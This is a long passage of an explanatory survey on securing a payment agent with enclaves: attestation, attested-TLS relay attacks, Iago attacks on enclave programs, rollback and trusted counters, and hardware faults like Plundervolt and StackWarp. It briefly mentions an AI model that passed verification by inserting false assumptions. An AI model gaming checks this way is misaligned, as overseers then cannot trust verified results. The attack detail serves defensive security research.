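3. The bank sends a fresh random number. The agent creates a signing key pair inside the enclave and gives the monitor a hash of the public key and the bank's number.
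4. The monitor combines this hash with the measurement and authenticates both. In Komodo only the same machine can check the result, so a trusted enclave has to turn it into a signature that outsiders can check.
5. The bank checks the signatures, starting from the hardware's key. It then compares the random number, the monitor's hash and the agent's measurement with the values it expects.
6. If everything matches, the bank accepts payment orders signed with the agent's key.

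The bank still needs a reason to believe that the hardware's key belongs to a genuine chip. In early SGX, according to an explanation quoted in Lampson's notes, only Intel could confirm this, so outsiders had to send each report to an Intel service. A host that can attack the hardware may also be able to forge the report, as Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes.

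A report covers the enclave's initial state, not what happens later, so it doesn't reveal that the host has restored an old total.

Komodo's test application suggests a partial remedy. It is a notary that numbers and signs documents, and it creates its signing key and counter when it first starts. If the host starts another copy, the counter begins again, but the new copy has a different key. A payment agent could likewise create a key when it starts and keep its total only in enclave memory. The bank would then have to refuse a second key on the same day, so a crash would stop the agent's payments until the next day.

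### Matching the proof to the running binary

Remote attestation also provides the missing link between P, the program in the theorem, and the program that the host actually runs. The argument has two premises:

> A binary *B* satisfies S whenever the assumptions A hold. The measurement calculated from *B* equals the measurement in the signed report.

If the hash function is secure and the report is genuine, the enclave started with *B*, so S holds as long as A does. If the host changes the limit from 100 to 100,000, the measurement changes and the bank rejects the altered agent's key.

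The proved code and the measured code can easily fail to match. Most proofs concern source code, while the measurement covers machine code, so the bank needs a compiler it trusts and a build process that always produces the same binary from the same source. The limit of 100 must also be in the measured pages, because the measurement doesn't cover an ordinary configuration file.

The bank should also check the software beneath the agent, since an altered monitor could report a false measurement. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says providers need to offer remote attestation of the entire trusted computing base.

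The record of a proof's assumptions should also be tied to the binary, but often it isn't. For each program, Philipp's system produces a manifest listing every assumption the proof still relies on. But no outside party yet signs these manifests or links them to the hash of a particular binary.

### Who runs the proof checker

With proof-carrying code, the host runs the proof checker because the host is at risk. For the payment agent, the bank or the owner is at risk, and a host's claim that the proof passed gives them little assurance. The bank or the owner can instead run the checker and calculate the expected measurement from the same binary. This is the simplest solution, but every user has to repeat the work after each update.

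In *Trust and Verify*, Birgersson, Artho and Balliu put the checker inside the enclave. Their system, TRUVALT, measures a main program, a copy of Dafny and the specifications of the functions it will run. The developer sends the implementations later as data. TRUVALT combines each one with the matching specification and runs Dafny. If the proof succeeds, the system translates the function into Python and stores it encrypted. Otherwise it keeps the old version. Users inspect the specifications once, and the developer can then replace the implementations without changing the measurement.

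In one test, a function was allowed to report a winning value only if more than half the votes supported it. The researchers changed "more than half" to "at least half" in the code, and Dafny rejected the change.

The arrangement depends heavily on the specification, because nobody has to read the code any more. In one example, TRUVALT counts taxis in part of a city, but the specification requires only that the answer be zero or more than 100, so a function that always returned zero would pass. If the payment agent's specification omitted the limit on the daily total, an update that removed that limit from the code would also pass.

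The prototype also assumes that someone has already removed dangerous statements from the developer's code. Otherwise, a program could pass verification by telling the verifier to assume something false. Philipp mentions an AI model that learned to do this.

Birgersson and colleagues tested 771 Dafny files, and the copy of Dafny in the enclave verified 747 of them. Verification took an average of 168 seconds per file inside the enclave and 2.3 seconds outside. They think this was mainly because verification needed more memory than the enclave had. The verified functions ran about 50 per cent slower inside the enclave than outside. A host can restore an old version of a function, which the researchers consider harmless because that version satisfied the same specification. They are right about code, but their argument wouldn't apply to data such as an old spending total.

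In *AGORA*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) want users to have to trust even less software. In particular, they don't want users to rely on one large automated prover such as Z3, which they point out has 532,000 lines of code. Agora checks binaries directly, so users don't have to trust the compiler that produced them. Untrusted tools analyse a binary and propose facts about it, such as that a certain register always holds a valid address. A small checker inside an enclave tests each proposed fact against the binary's instructions and works out what remains to be proved.

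Agora then offers anyone a reward for solving these remaining problems. If a solver submits a counterexample, the system can easily check it. It's much harder to tell whether someone who reports no counterexample has looked for one. Agora therefore mixes in disguised, invented problems that do have counterexamples. Anyone who skips the work will probably miss one and lose the reward. The system records the results on a blockchain, and users can check by remote attestation that the genuine Agora software produced them.

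This gives statistical evidence instead of a proof. If 70 per cent of the submissions use different methods, after 21 reports of no counterexample there is a more than 99 per cent chance that at least ten different methods have been used to check a given function. Those methods could all have missed the same bug. Chen and colleagues also run several standard provers themselves, so the result shouldn't be worse than relying on those. The two policies they tested, memory isolation and protection against one hardware attack, are much simpler than a limit on daily spending.

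In both systems, the checker runs in an enclave whose measurement the user must confirm. The user still has to examine the checker's code or trust someone who has, but one examination can serve many programs.

### A genuine report on the wrong connection

The bank or owner also has to know that the connection leads to the enclave described in the report. Most systems send the report while setting up a connection with TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. This is called attested TLS. In 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that several versions of it are insecure.

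*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* reports diversion attacks on Intel's RA-TLS and on a draft internet standard. In a diversion attack, a connection meant for one machine goes to another that the attacker has compromised but the client still accepts. This is possible because a measurement identifies the software but not whose machine is running it.

In a relay attack, the client receives a genuine report from the right enclave, but its encrypted connection is to the attacker. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, describe finding these attacks with ProVerif, a tool that takes a description of a protocol and searches for any sequence of messages that would let an attacker break a stated property. They started from a version of the protocol in which they had already fixed the diversion attacks, and tested whether a report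 the client accepts always belongs to the same connection as the keys that encrypt the client's data.

An enclave can try to ensure this by including something from the connection in the signed report. The researchers tested seven choices with ProVerif and found all of them insecure.

| Included in the report | Used in, according to Sardar and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The client's random number from TLS | – |
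| A separate random number for attestation | – |
| A value that TLS derives early in the setup | – |
| The server's public key | – |
| The attestation number and the early value | – |
| The attestation number and the public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Meta's AI system, a Confidential Computing Consortium project |
| The attestation number, the early value and the public key | A draft internet standard |

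Random numbers do prevent attackers from reusing old reports. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an earlier weakness in Meta's system that let an attacker who had compromised one connection reuse its report indefinitely. Meta fixed this by including the client's random number in each report. But an attacker can still forward a new random number to the genuine enclave and get a new report back.

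Adding the server's public key to the report helps only while the matching private key stays secret. Suppose the payment agent's owner wants to send it a bank password, and an attacker has a copy of the private key that the agent's enclave uses for TLS. The attacker intercepts the owner's connection and forwards the owner's random number to the enclave, which returns a genuine report with the right measurement, number and public key. The attacker passes the report to the owner, uses the stolen private key to complete the connection, and reads the password when the owner sends it.

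The attacker couldn't sign payment orders this way if the agent kept a separate signing key that hadn't leaked. The bank checks the signature on each order, so it doesn't matter who delivers the order. But anything the owner sends to the agent would be at risk.

People disagree about how likely the key is to leak. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, a summary of the published vulnerability in Cocos AI, an attacker needs physical access or an advanced side-channel attack to get it. Sardar and colleagues say that attested TLS fails in practice even without physical access. In slides from July, Sardar (2026) gives two examples: a software bug could expose the key, or someone else could have it because they supplied it when the agent started. Both seem realistic, particularly since the host may control how the agent starts. The official severity score of 7.5 out of 10 reflects both views,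 because it combines serious consequences with an attack that is local and complex (vuln.today, *CVE-2026-33697*, 2026).

Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the report after the connection is established. The report can then include a value derived from the secret the two ends share. An attacker in the middle shares one secret with the client and a different one with the enclave, so a report made for one connection doesn't match the other.

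Several developers have accepted the finding. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* acknowledges that its own system and the three others were vulnerable to relay attacks. The Consortium's project closed its code repository in July 2026, and the draft standard was withdrawn a day later. In September, another company, Privasys, moved to reports after connection. Sardar and colleagues wrote that month that Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable. Their document is an unfinished draft by the people who found the flaws, but a conference has accepted the research paper behind it after peer review.

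Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the problem lies in one way of linking a report to a network connection, not in the hardware. He works for Anjuna, which says its own product already avoids the flaw, but his description fits the research. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes another defence, in which the client also checks that the machine belongs to an organisation it trusts to prevent physical attacks. This would stop many attacks that divert the client to a stranger's computer, but it wouldn't help an owner whose adversary is the organisation that runs the machine.

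## False inputs from the host: Iago attacks and the BesFS file system

Even if the enclave isolates the payment agent perfectly and the host hasn't changed its code, the agent can't open a file, read the clock or receive a message on its own. It has to make a system call, which is a request to the operating system's kernel, and it continues with whatever value the kernel returns. The host controls the kernel, so it chooses that value.

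In *Towards Application Security on Untrusted Operating Systems* (2008), Ports and Garfinkel examined what a hostile kernel could do with this power. They had worked on Overshadow, a system that uses a hypervisor to hide a program's memory from the operating system. In one example, a web server asks for the file that contains its home page, and the kernel instead opens the file that contains the server's private key. The key file is genuine and decrypts correctly, so encryption doesn't help, and the server sends its key to the visitor.

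They also describe a program that asks the kernel for a lock so that only one of its threads can change shared data at a time. A hostile kernel can give the lock to two threads at once. If the payment agent's total for the day is 60 and two threads each handle a request for 40, both read 60 and save 100, but the bank receives orders for 140 units.

### Memory that was already in use

Checkoway and Shacham showed in *Iago Attacks* (2013) that false answers can also give the kernel control of the program itself. They named the attacks after the villain of *Othello* because the kernel makes the program work against itself just by communicating with it.

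In their simplest example, the program asks the kernel for a new 1,024-byte block of memory, and the kernel returns the block's starting address. The program then reads data from a file or a network connection into the block. It relies on the block not overlapping memory that is already in use, which an honest kernel guarantees. A hostile kernel returns an address on the program's stack, which holds the address of the instruction to run when the current function finishes. The incoming data overwrites that address with one the host has chosen, and the program jumps there when the function finishes.

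In this attack, the program overwrites its own stack, and the kernel never accesses the protected memory. Isolation does not prevent this because the program is allowed to write to its own stack.

Programs don't have to make these two calls directly to be at risk, because the standard C library makes similar calls for them. Checkoway and Shacham took over a four-line program that only requested 100 bytes of memory. They also got a test server from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, to print its private key. They ran these experiments on ordinary Linux with a modified kernel, and they say they haven't broken Overshadow.

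Another of their attacks exploits the request for a process number, which Overshadow's designers had considered safe enough to leave alone. The Apache web server's encryption module starts several worker processes with identical random data. Each worker mixes in its process number and the time so that its random values will differ from the others'. If the kernel gives two workers the same number and time, they generate the same values, and the kernel can replay a customer's recorded connection to the second worker. A single money transfer could then happen several times.

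In *Emilia* (2021), Cui, Zhao and Lie ran 17 programs and libraries while replacing the kernel's answers with false ones, to find out how common such weaknesses are. They found 51 flaws that could corrupt memory, and nearly every program had at least one. In most cases the program accepted a false length. For example, OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, asks the kernel for text up to a certain length, and the kernel reports how long the text is. OpenSSH then writes a zero at that position to mark the end. If the kernel reports too large a number, OpenSSH writes the zero elsewhere in memory.

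### Would verified code have been safe?

That depends on how the proof models the kernel. There are two ways to specify the answer to a request for *n* bytes of memory:

When a program requests *n* bytes of memory, an honest kernel returns the address of a block of that size that overlaps no memory in use, but a hostile kernel can return any address.

Under the first specification, the two-step program is easy to prove correct, but the proof gives no protection against the Iago attack because the false address breaks one of the assumptions in A. Under the second specification, the proof fails at the step where the program writes to *p*, since the write might overwrite the stack. The proof succeeds only after the developer adds a check that stops the program if the block overlaps anything in use.

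So a proof against a hostile kernel shows developers where they need checks. Dongol's proofs about enclave programs are of this kind.

The proof also has to cover the libraries. The weakness in the four-line program was in the C library's memory code, so verifying only the four lines wouldn't have revealed it. The check is also hard because some programs place new memory over old for good reasons. Checkoway and Shacham thought a checker might need a complete model of how the kernel manages memory. They left open whether a program can check every answer from the kernel immediately or has to compare some with later ones. According to Cui and colleagues, almost all isolation systems have since added their own memory handling to deal with this attack.

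### BesFS: a file system that distrusts the kernel

Shinde, Hobor and colleagues (2018) designed BesFS, a file system library that treats the operating system as hostile. It runs inside an SGX enclave, between the program and the operating system. The operating system still stores the files, in encrypted form, but BesFS checks each response against its own records and stops the program if they conflict. Earlier verified file systems assumed an honest operating system, so they couldn't protect programs from a hostile one.

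Encrypting the files isn't enough, because the kernel can still falsely report that a file doesn't exist. In one of the paper's examples, a server records votes in a log and creates an empty log if none exists. If the kernel reports "no such file" when the log does exist, the server starts again with an empty one. Graphene-SGX and Panoply, two systems for running ordinary programs in enclaves, passed this false error on to the program. The payment agent could lose its total this way, as it could through Verdi's restart bug.

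As Lie and colleagues had done for XOM, Shinde and colleagues defined correct behaviour and treated any deviation as an attack. BesFS keeps a record of which paths exist, the size and permissions of each file, which files are open, and how far the program has read in each. Five properties must always hold. In simplified form, they are:

1. Every path has its own identifier, which no other path shares.
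2. Every open file has a path.
3. No file is open twice.
4. The current position in an open file is never past the end.
5. Every position before the end of a file has content.

The interface has 15 core calls, such as open, read, write and remove. Each has a precondition and a rule about how it may change the state. A read requires the file to be open and have enough bytes left. It must give the program the bytes on record, move the position forward by that number of bytes, and change nothing else.

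The first of the two main theorems covers a single call:

> If state S has the five properties and meets a call's precondition, and the call turns S into S′, then S′ also has the five properties and the change from S to S′ follows the call's rule.

The second theorem uses induction to extend this to any sequence of calls, starting from an empty file system. Together with 167 lemmas, the theorems take up 4,625 lines in the proof assistant Coq. The whole project took about two person-years.

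In Coq, a function called twice with the same arguments always returns the same result, but a hostile kernel can return different results for the same call. To model such a kernel, Shinde and colleagues gave every call to it an extra argument, a counter that goes up by one each time, so that no two calls have the same arguments.

BesFS can detect false file contents without keeping whole files in the enclave. It stores an authentication tag for each page of a file inside the enclave and checks the page the host returns against it. If the host returns a page from another file or an older version of the right page, the tag doesn't match. So while the payment agent is running, it either reads back the total it last saved or stops.

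### What the host can still do to BesFS, and what it costs

The proof assumes that every call to the kernel eventually returns, but the host can withhold a reply and leave the program waiting. BesFS doesn't protect confidentiality beyond encrypting the files, and it doesn't check the times at which files were last changed. One lemma assumes that the host can't forge authentication tags. Everything that isn't a file operation, such as the network and the clock, is outside the proof.

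The proof also covers only the Coq version of BesFS, while the enclave runs 1,449 lines of unverified C. Coq can translate its programs into three other languages, but none would run in an SGX enclave at the time, so Shinde and colleagues translated BesFS into C by hand, line by line. They tested the C version with false return values in 687 test cases, and it caught every one. They had derived the tests from the proof's conditions, so the tests were unlikely to find an attack that those conditions missed.

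The proof exposed mistakes. For example, an early version required the current position to be less than the file's size, which is impossible in a new, empty file, where both are zero. Checks in BesFS also revealed that Panoply returned wrong error codes in seven functions.

The measured cost depends on how much a program uses files. The figures compare programs with and without BesFS in an enclave.

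| Workload | Cost of BesFS |
|---|---|
| Individual file operations | 3.1 times slower on average |
| Heavy reading and writing | 4.8 times less data per second |
| Mostly calculation | 12 per cent slower on average |
| A database client | 72.5 per cent slower |
| Image recognition | About 1 per cent |

Most of this overhead comes from encryption. The image-recognition programs already decrypted their files, so BesFS added little overhead to them. The payment agent saves only one small file per order, so BesFS would barely slow it down.

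Across the benchmarks, BesFS could protect all but eight of 235,008 file-related calls. But one real program, the H2O web server, couldn't run on it because several of its threads use the same file at once.

### Inputs the agent can check, and inputs it can't

An agent can check an input if it already has something to compare it with, such as its own request, a record of earlier calls or someone's public key. Cui and colleagues' classification of the 51 flaws shows how widely such checks apply.

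| Type | Example of a false answer | Flaws | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | An error code that doesn't exist | 1 | Compare with a fixed list |
| Local | More bytes than the program asked for | 41 | Compare with the request |
| Stateful | Data that the program never registered | 6 | Keep a record of earlier calls |
| Unauthenticated channel | An altered message between two parts of the program | 1 | Authenticate messages |
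| External | A false file size | 2 | Protect the information cryptographically |

Checks that need no memory of earlier calls would deal with the first two types, or 82.4 per cent of the flaws. Designers still use such checks. The system in *More Granular, Less Trust* (2026), for example, compares the lengths the kernel returns with the size of the buffer. When an enclave holds a whole virtual machine, the hypervisor or a virtual device can also supply false values, and *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Containers* (2025) reports tests for those.

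The 82.4 per cent figure makes the problem look easier to solve than it is for an agent, because Cui and colleagues counted only flaws that corrupt memory, which a false clock doesn't do. The payment agent resets its total when a new day begins, so a host that moves the clock forward by a day gets another 100 units. Checking that the clock never goes backwards wouldn't reveal this attack. Ports and Garfinkel saw little alternative to a trusted clock or a trusted source of random numbers.

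A signed message from a time server the owner trusts would help, since an honest server won't sign Tuesday's date on Monday. But on Tuesday morning the host could withhold the new date while the agent signs orders for 100 units under Monday's allowance, then deliver it so that the agent signs orders for 100 more. To prevent this, the agent could write the date it is using on each order, and the bank could reject orders with yesterday's date.

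The host can also withhold messages. If it discards the owner's order to stop all payments, the agent can't tell this apart from a day on which the owner sent nothing. Signatures don't help, because there is no message to check. The owner can instead have the agent pay only on days when it has received a signed permission. The host can then stop the payments by withholding the permission, but it could stop them anyway.

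The host can also return false error messages. Ports and Garfinkel note that a program can detect a false "no such file" by checking a trusted record of file names, but can't easily verify "network unreachable". They considered the risk limited because most programs respond to a failed call by ignoring the error, trying again or stopping.

Sensor readings are even harder to check if the host owns the sensor. *Ringmaster* (2026) says that encryption and authentication can stop many Iago attacks through files and networks, but that programs shouldn't blindly trust data from the host's devices when safety is at stake. It suggests that a hidden watermark might reveal tampering with LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. The watermark wouldn't reveal that someone had put a cardboard wall in front of a working sensor.

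### Signing for 90 units twice

The agent can encrypt and authenticate a file it saves with a key that never leaves the enclave, but an old copy of the file also passes the check, as with Dongol's password token. The table shows the payment agent's steps on a Tuesday when the clock is correct.

| Step | Saved file | Signed on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts and reads Monday's file | Monday, total 70 | 0 |
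| It resets the total and signs an order for 90 | Tuesday, total 90 | 90 |
| The host stops the agent and restores Monday's file | Monday, total 70 | 90 |
| The agent restarts, resets the total and signs another 90 | Tuesday, total 90 | 180 |

The agent acted correctly on the information it had. In each run, it read a valid file, found that a new day had begun, and signed orders for fewer than 100 units. The proof covers both runs if it applies to each run separately and includes the assumption that the file is the latest one.

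No extra check inside the agent could fix this, because by the emulation argument the restarted agent must behave exactly like one that has signed nothing that day. To tell the two situations apart, the agent needs information from something the host can't restore to an earlier state.

*Chimera* (2026) says that enclaves still lack "state continuity", the guarantee that an interrupted program resumes in the state in which it stopped. Shinde and colleagues say BesFS prevents rollbacks across restarts, but they don't describe a mechanism, and the two main theorems don't mention restarts.

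The host may be able to roll back the program as well. On some enclave systems, a developer can let every version of a program open the same saved files, which makes updates easier. A host can then reinstall an old version with a known bug and use the bug to access the current data. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes a design that guards against rollback of both the program and its data.

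### Trusted counters

A trusted counter is a number in protected hardware that can go up but never down. When the agent saves its file, it increments the counter and writes the new number in the file. When it restarts, it compares the number in the file with the counter. If the counter is at 42 and the host provides a file numbered 41, the agent refuses to start.

If the agent increments the counter before saving the file and the machine crashes in between, the newest saved file has a number that doesn't match the counter. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) points out that the program can't distinguish this crash from an attack, so it may flag an honest host as malicious.

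Saving the file before incrementing the counter is worse. Suppose the counter is at 41 and the agent's total is zero. The host sends a request for 1 unit, lets the agent save file 42 with a total of 1, and cuts the power before the counter moves. It then restarts the agent with file 41 and sends a request for 90 units. The agent saves a different file 42, with a total of 90, increments the counter and signs the order. The host now restarts the agent with the first file 42. The file's number matches the counter, so the agent will sign orders for another 99 units.

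The protected hardware can prevent this by storing a hash of the latest file instead of a number. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) proposes writing such a hash to the counter periodically. The payment agent would have to do this for every order. It would save the new file next to the old one, replace the stored hash, and only then sign. If a crash comes before the hash changes, the old file is still valid and the agent hasn't signed anything. If it comes afterwards, the new file is valid and the agent has at worst wasted part of its allowance.

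Real counters don't handle frequent updates well. *CRISP* (2024) says that speed and usage limits made Intel's SGX counters impractical. The counters in Trusted Platform Modules, security chips found in many computers, are also slow and wear out fairly quickly. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) avoids the wear by changing the counter far less often. Its program, PALÆMON, starts only if the version in its database equals the counter, and then increments the counter before accepting any request. While it runs, the database is one step behind, so a second copy can't start from the same data. But after a crash the version and the counter still differ and the program won't restart by itself, so a host could lock the payment agent out by cutting the power.

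A hardware counter also belongs to one machine, but cloud companies routinely move programs between machines. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) says that counters alone can't prevent rollback if they can't move with the program. Its system sends the counter's value with the program and stops the move if the value doesn't load correctly on the new machine.

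With any of these counters, the agent's owner trusts the chip, its maker and the connection between the chip and the enclave.

### Replicated logs and outside record-keepers

The agent can also keep its version number on other computers. In the simplest kind of replicated log, four machines each store the version number and hash of the latest file, signed by the agent. The agent signs a payment order only after three of them have confirmed the new entry. When it restarts, it sends the machines a fresh random number, waits for three signed replies that include it, and uses the highest version among them.

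Any two groups of three machines chosen from the four share at least two members. If one of these two is dishonest and returns an old entry, the other still returns the latest. A dishonest machine can't invent a higher number because it can't forge the agent's signature. The fresh random number prevents the host from replaying old replies. The system also keeps working if one machine doesn't reply.

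The owner has to trust that at most one of the four machines is dishonest or has gone back to an old state. This is only plausible if different organisations run the machines, as with voting among hosts in the 1990s. ROTE, a system from 2017, uses several remote enclaves as a shared counter. According to *CRISP*, ROTE performs better than hardware counters but its complexity has hindered adoption.

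According to *CVM-Store* (2026), confidential virtual machines, which are enclaves that hold a whole operating system, have no trusted counters of their own and must rely on another trusted party to check whether their data is current. Contacting that party for every change would be slow, so CVM-Store groups changes into batches. The host can still undo any changes made since the last confirmed batch, up to one batch in the safer mode and two in the faster one. A payment agent that used CVM-Store should wait for confirmation before releasing an order.

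Owners sometimes need to restore an old state, for instance after a faulty update, but a strict counter treats this as an attack. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) proposes secure rollbacks that leave a record for auditors.

The payment agent has a simpler option because all its orders go to the same bank, which can act as the outside record-keeper. If the agent numbers its orders, the order it signs after a rollback will have the same number as an earlier one, and the bank can reject it. But the host could still deliver order 17 from one run and order 18 from another, so each order must also state the day's total so far, which the bank compares with its own records. A bank that checks totals might as well enforce the limit of 100 itself. An agent that sends messages to many different people can't use this method because no single recipient sees everything it sends.

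## Attacks on the hardware beneath enclaves, and devices that respond to tampering

An enclave can check every answer from the kernel and keep its version number in a trusted counter, but it still needs the processor to execute its instructions correctly. The payment agent's proof assumes that the processor adds correctly, and the proofs of seL4 and Komodo make similar assumptions. Since 2019, researchers have repeatedly found ways for a host to violate such assumptions, often without physical access to the machine.

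### Correct code that computes wrong results

In December 2019, Kit Murdock, David Oswald and colleagues disclosed Plundervolt, an attack on Intel's SGX. A processor that gets too little voltage may not finish a calculation in time and so produce a wrong result. Many Intel processors let the operating system lower the voltage to save power. The researchers lowered it while an enclave was running, just enough to corrupt an occasional multiplication without crashing the machine. The attack worked without changing the enclave's code or breaking SGX's protection of its memory.

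Plundervolt used software to push hardware outside its normal operating conditions, which required administrator rights but no physical access. One of seL4's listed assumptions is that the hardware stays within those conditions.

One wrong result can be enough to reveal a signing key. In RSA, a common signature method, the public key contains an exponent *e* and a number *N*, which is the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*. A valid signature *s* on a message *m* satisfies this condition:

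> *s*^*e* leaves the same remainder as *m* when divided by *N*.

Most programs save time by calculating the signature separately for *p* and for *q* and then combining the two halves. Take *p* = 5, *q* = 11, *N* = 55, *e* = 3 and *m* = 2. The correct signature is 18, because 18³ = 5,832, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. Suppose a fault spoils only the half for *q*, and the program outputs 8 instead. Then 8³ − 2 = 510, and the largest number that divides both 510 and 55 is 5, one of the secret primes. Anyone who has the message, the public key and the faulty signature can do this calculation quickly, even when *N* has hundreds of digits.

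Murdock and colleagues recovered an RSA key this way, and used a related technique to recover an AES encryption key. They also got correct code to write outside the memory it had reserved by making the processor miscalculate an address. A proof that the payment agent never reveals its key wouldn't have covered any of these attacks.

The agent could check each signature with the public key before releasing it. This would catch the faulty 8, unless the host also disturbed the check. A proof can allow for particular faults, such as one wrong multiplication per signature, but nobody can prove anything useful if any instruction may go wrong at any time. Intel addressed the cause by releasing updates that lock the voltage, and a remote party can use attestation to check whether a machine has them.

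### Attacks that need only software

Cloud companies now often protect whole virtual machines instead of single programs, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Both are meant to keep the cloud company's hypervisor out of a customer's virtual machine. Recent attacks on these technologies differ in what the host needs to carry them out and in whether an update can stop them.

| Attack | Made public | What the host needs | Fix |
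|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | Updates from July 2025 |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and motherboard firmware | Updates from November 2025 |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | Updates from August 2026 |
| Mior | November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and motherboard firmware | Updates from August 2026 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Control of the software, and physical access | None; out of scope for Intel and AMD |
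| DDRop | September 2026 | Control of the software, and brief physical access | None; out of scope for Intel and AMD |

StackWarp attacks AMD processors. A program keeps temporary values in a region of memory called the stack, and a register called the stack pointer marks the program's current position there. Proofs about machine code assume that only the program's own instructions change this register. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), a hypervisor could use an undocumented setting to move the pointer inside a protected virtual machine if the attacker had a thread running on the same processor core. If the pointer is one place off, the payment agent might read the amount of the latest request where it expects the day's total.

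The researchers, from the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany, recovered an RSA key from a single faulty signature, got past password checks, and ran their own code in the virtual machine's kernel. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw 3.2 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 4.6 on a newer one. The scores are low partly because the scale marks down attacks that require administrator rights, which suits most software but not confidential computing, where the administrator is the adversary.

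AMD lists its first two generations of server processors as unaffected, but the press reported that the flaw affects all five. The older chips don't support SEV-SNP, which may explain the difference. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) concludes that SEV-SNP's integrity guarantees don't hold while simultaneous multithreading lets each core run two threads at once. It advises operators to turn multithreading off temporarily for virtual machines that particularly need integrity, and to install AMD's updates.

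*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that the host makes before any customer's program starts. SEV-SNP keeps a table, similar to Komodo's page database, that controls access to each page of memory. A small security processor on AMD's chip fills in this table when SEV-SNP starts. But the host controls the motherboard's firmware, which sets some of the rules for where data travels inside the chip. The attack uses these rules to misdirect the security processor's writes, so the table never receives its protective entries. SEV-SNP then reports that it started successfully.

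Tom's Hardware reports that the attack worked every time and gave the hypervisor full access to a protected virtual machine's memory. The researchers also switched on a debug mode after the customer had checked the attestation report, and forged reports so that an altered program would pass as a trusted one.

The false assumption here is that data arrives when a trusted component writes it to memory. Komodo's proof makes the same assumption about its monitor. Having the security processor read the table back might not have helped, because in Mior, a later attack by researchers at the same university, ETH Zurich, the host redirects both reads and writes to a device it controls. This satisfies the security processor's checks while the real protections remain uninitialised (XCA, *Mior*, 2026).

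AMD says customers needn't trust the motherboard firmware, so Fabricked falls within its threat model, and AMD fixed it. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the new firmware and the lowest version number that an attestation report should show. The bank therefore has to check the version as well as the measurement. A machine with old firmware can't simply report a newer version, because AMD's chips derive the signing key partly from the version number.

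But updates take time to reach customers. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* says AMD's first fixes for Mior and for Skyfall, which lets a hypervisor read protected data, were dated 12 August. AMD planned to give server makers the remaining firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Customers then have to get it from the server makers.

Most of these findings concern AMD, but this doesn't show that Intel's processors are safer. AMD had published enough about its processors for Schlüter and colleagues to study them. They also considered Intel, but gave up because they found its check on routing proprietary and undocumented.

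### Reading encrypted memory from outside

The TEE.fail attack requires physical access to the server. It uses a device, built for under $1,000, that inspects all traffic to the server's DDR5 memory, the type in current servers (The Hacker News, 2025). According to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel, and the attack takes three minutes.

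The attack undermines the assumption that someone who sees only encrypted data learns nothing about its contents. In simplified form, TDX and SEV-SNP both encrypt memory like this:

> *C* = E(*k*, *a*, *m*)

Here *m* is the data, *a* is its address, and *k* is a secret key in the processor. *C* depends on nothing else, so the same data at the same address always gives the same *C*. If the payment agent keeps writing either 0 or 1 to one location, an observer sees only two encrypted values there and may work out which is which. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the method as building a dictionary from encrypted values to their meanings. Wilke's doctoral dissertation on these processors also shows that changes in such encrypted values can leak the underlying data.

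The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. A host with such a key can sign a report for any measurement without running an enclave. The bank then can't distinguish P from P′, even by checking signatures carefully.

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel said TEE.fail did not change its earlier, similar position.

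### Why large encrypted memories lack freshness

The same formula shows why a processor can't recognise old data. Suppose the agent's total was 20 this morning and is now 90. The encrypted form of 20 still decrypts to 20, because neither the key nor the address has changed. An attacker who can put it back in memory can therefore restore the old total without knowing what the encrypted data means.

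As with saved files, an authentication tag doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can restore the old value and its old tag together. Including a version number in the tag would help if the processor knew every block's current version. But a terabyte of memory contains about 17 billion 64-byte blocks, and the chip has no room for that many version numbers.

The version numbers therefore have to go into ordinary memory, where they need version numbers of their own. They form a tree in which each node protects several nodes or blocks below it, and only the number at the top has to stay on the chip. To restore an old total unnoticed, an attacker would have to restore every number above it, including the one on the chip, which the attacker can't reach.

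Early versions of SGX used such a tree, typically for 128 megabytes of protected memory. If each node covers eight items, a tree for 128 megabytes needs seven levels, and one for a terabyte needs twelve. Reading one block from the terabyte can therefore require checking up to twelve other values, although caching avoids many of these checks. *SecDDR* (2022) attributes the slowdown in secure memories to such extra accesses. The tree also takes up about a seventh as much space as the data, or about 146 gigabytes for a terabyte.

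Intel dropped the tree when it redesigned SGX to protect much larger memories, and TDX doesn't have one either. AMD's memory encryption never used one. The researchers who built Battering RAM, an earlier physical attack on DDR4 memory, told The Hacker News (2025) that both companies had left out freshness checks to protect larger memories. They thought a defence would require redesigning the memory encryption.

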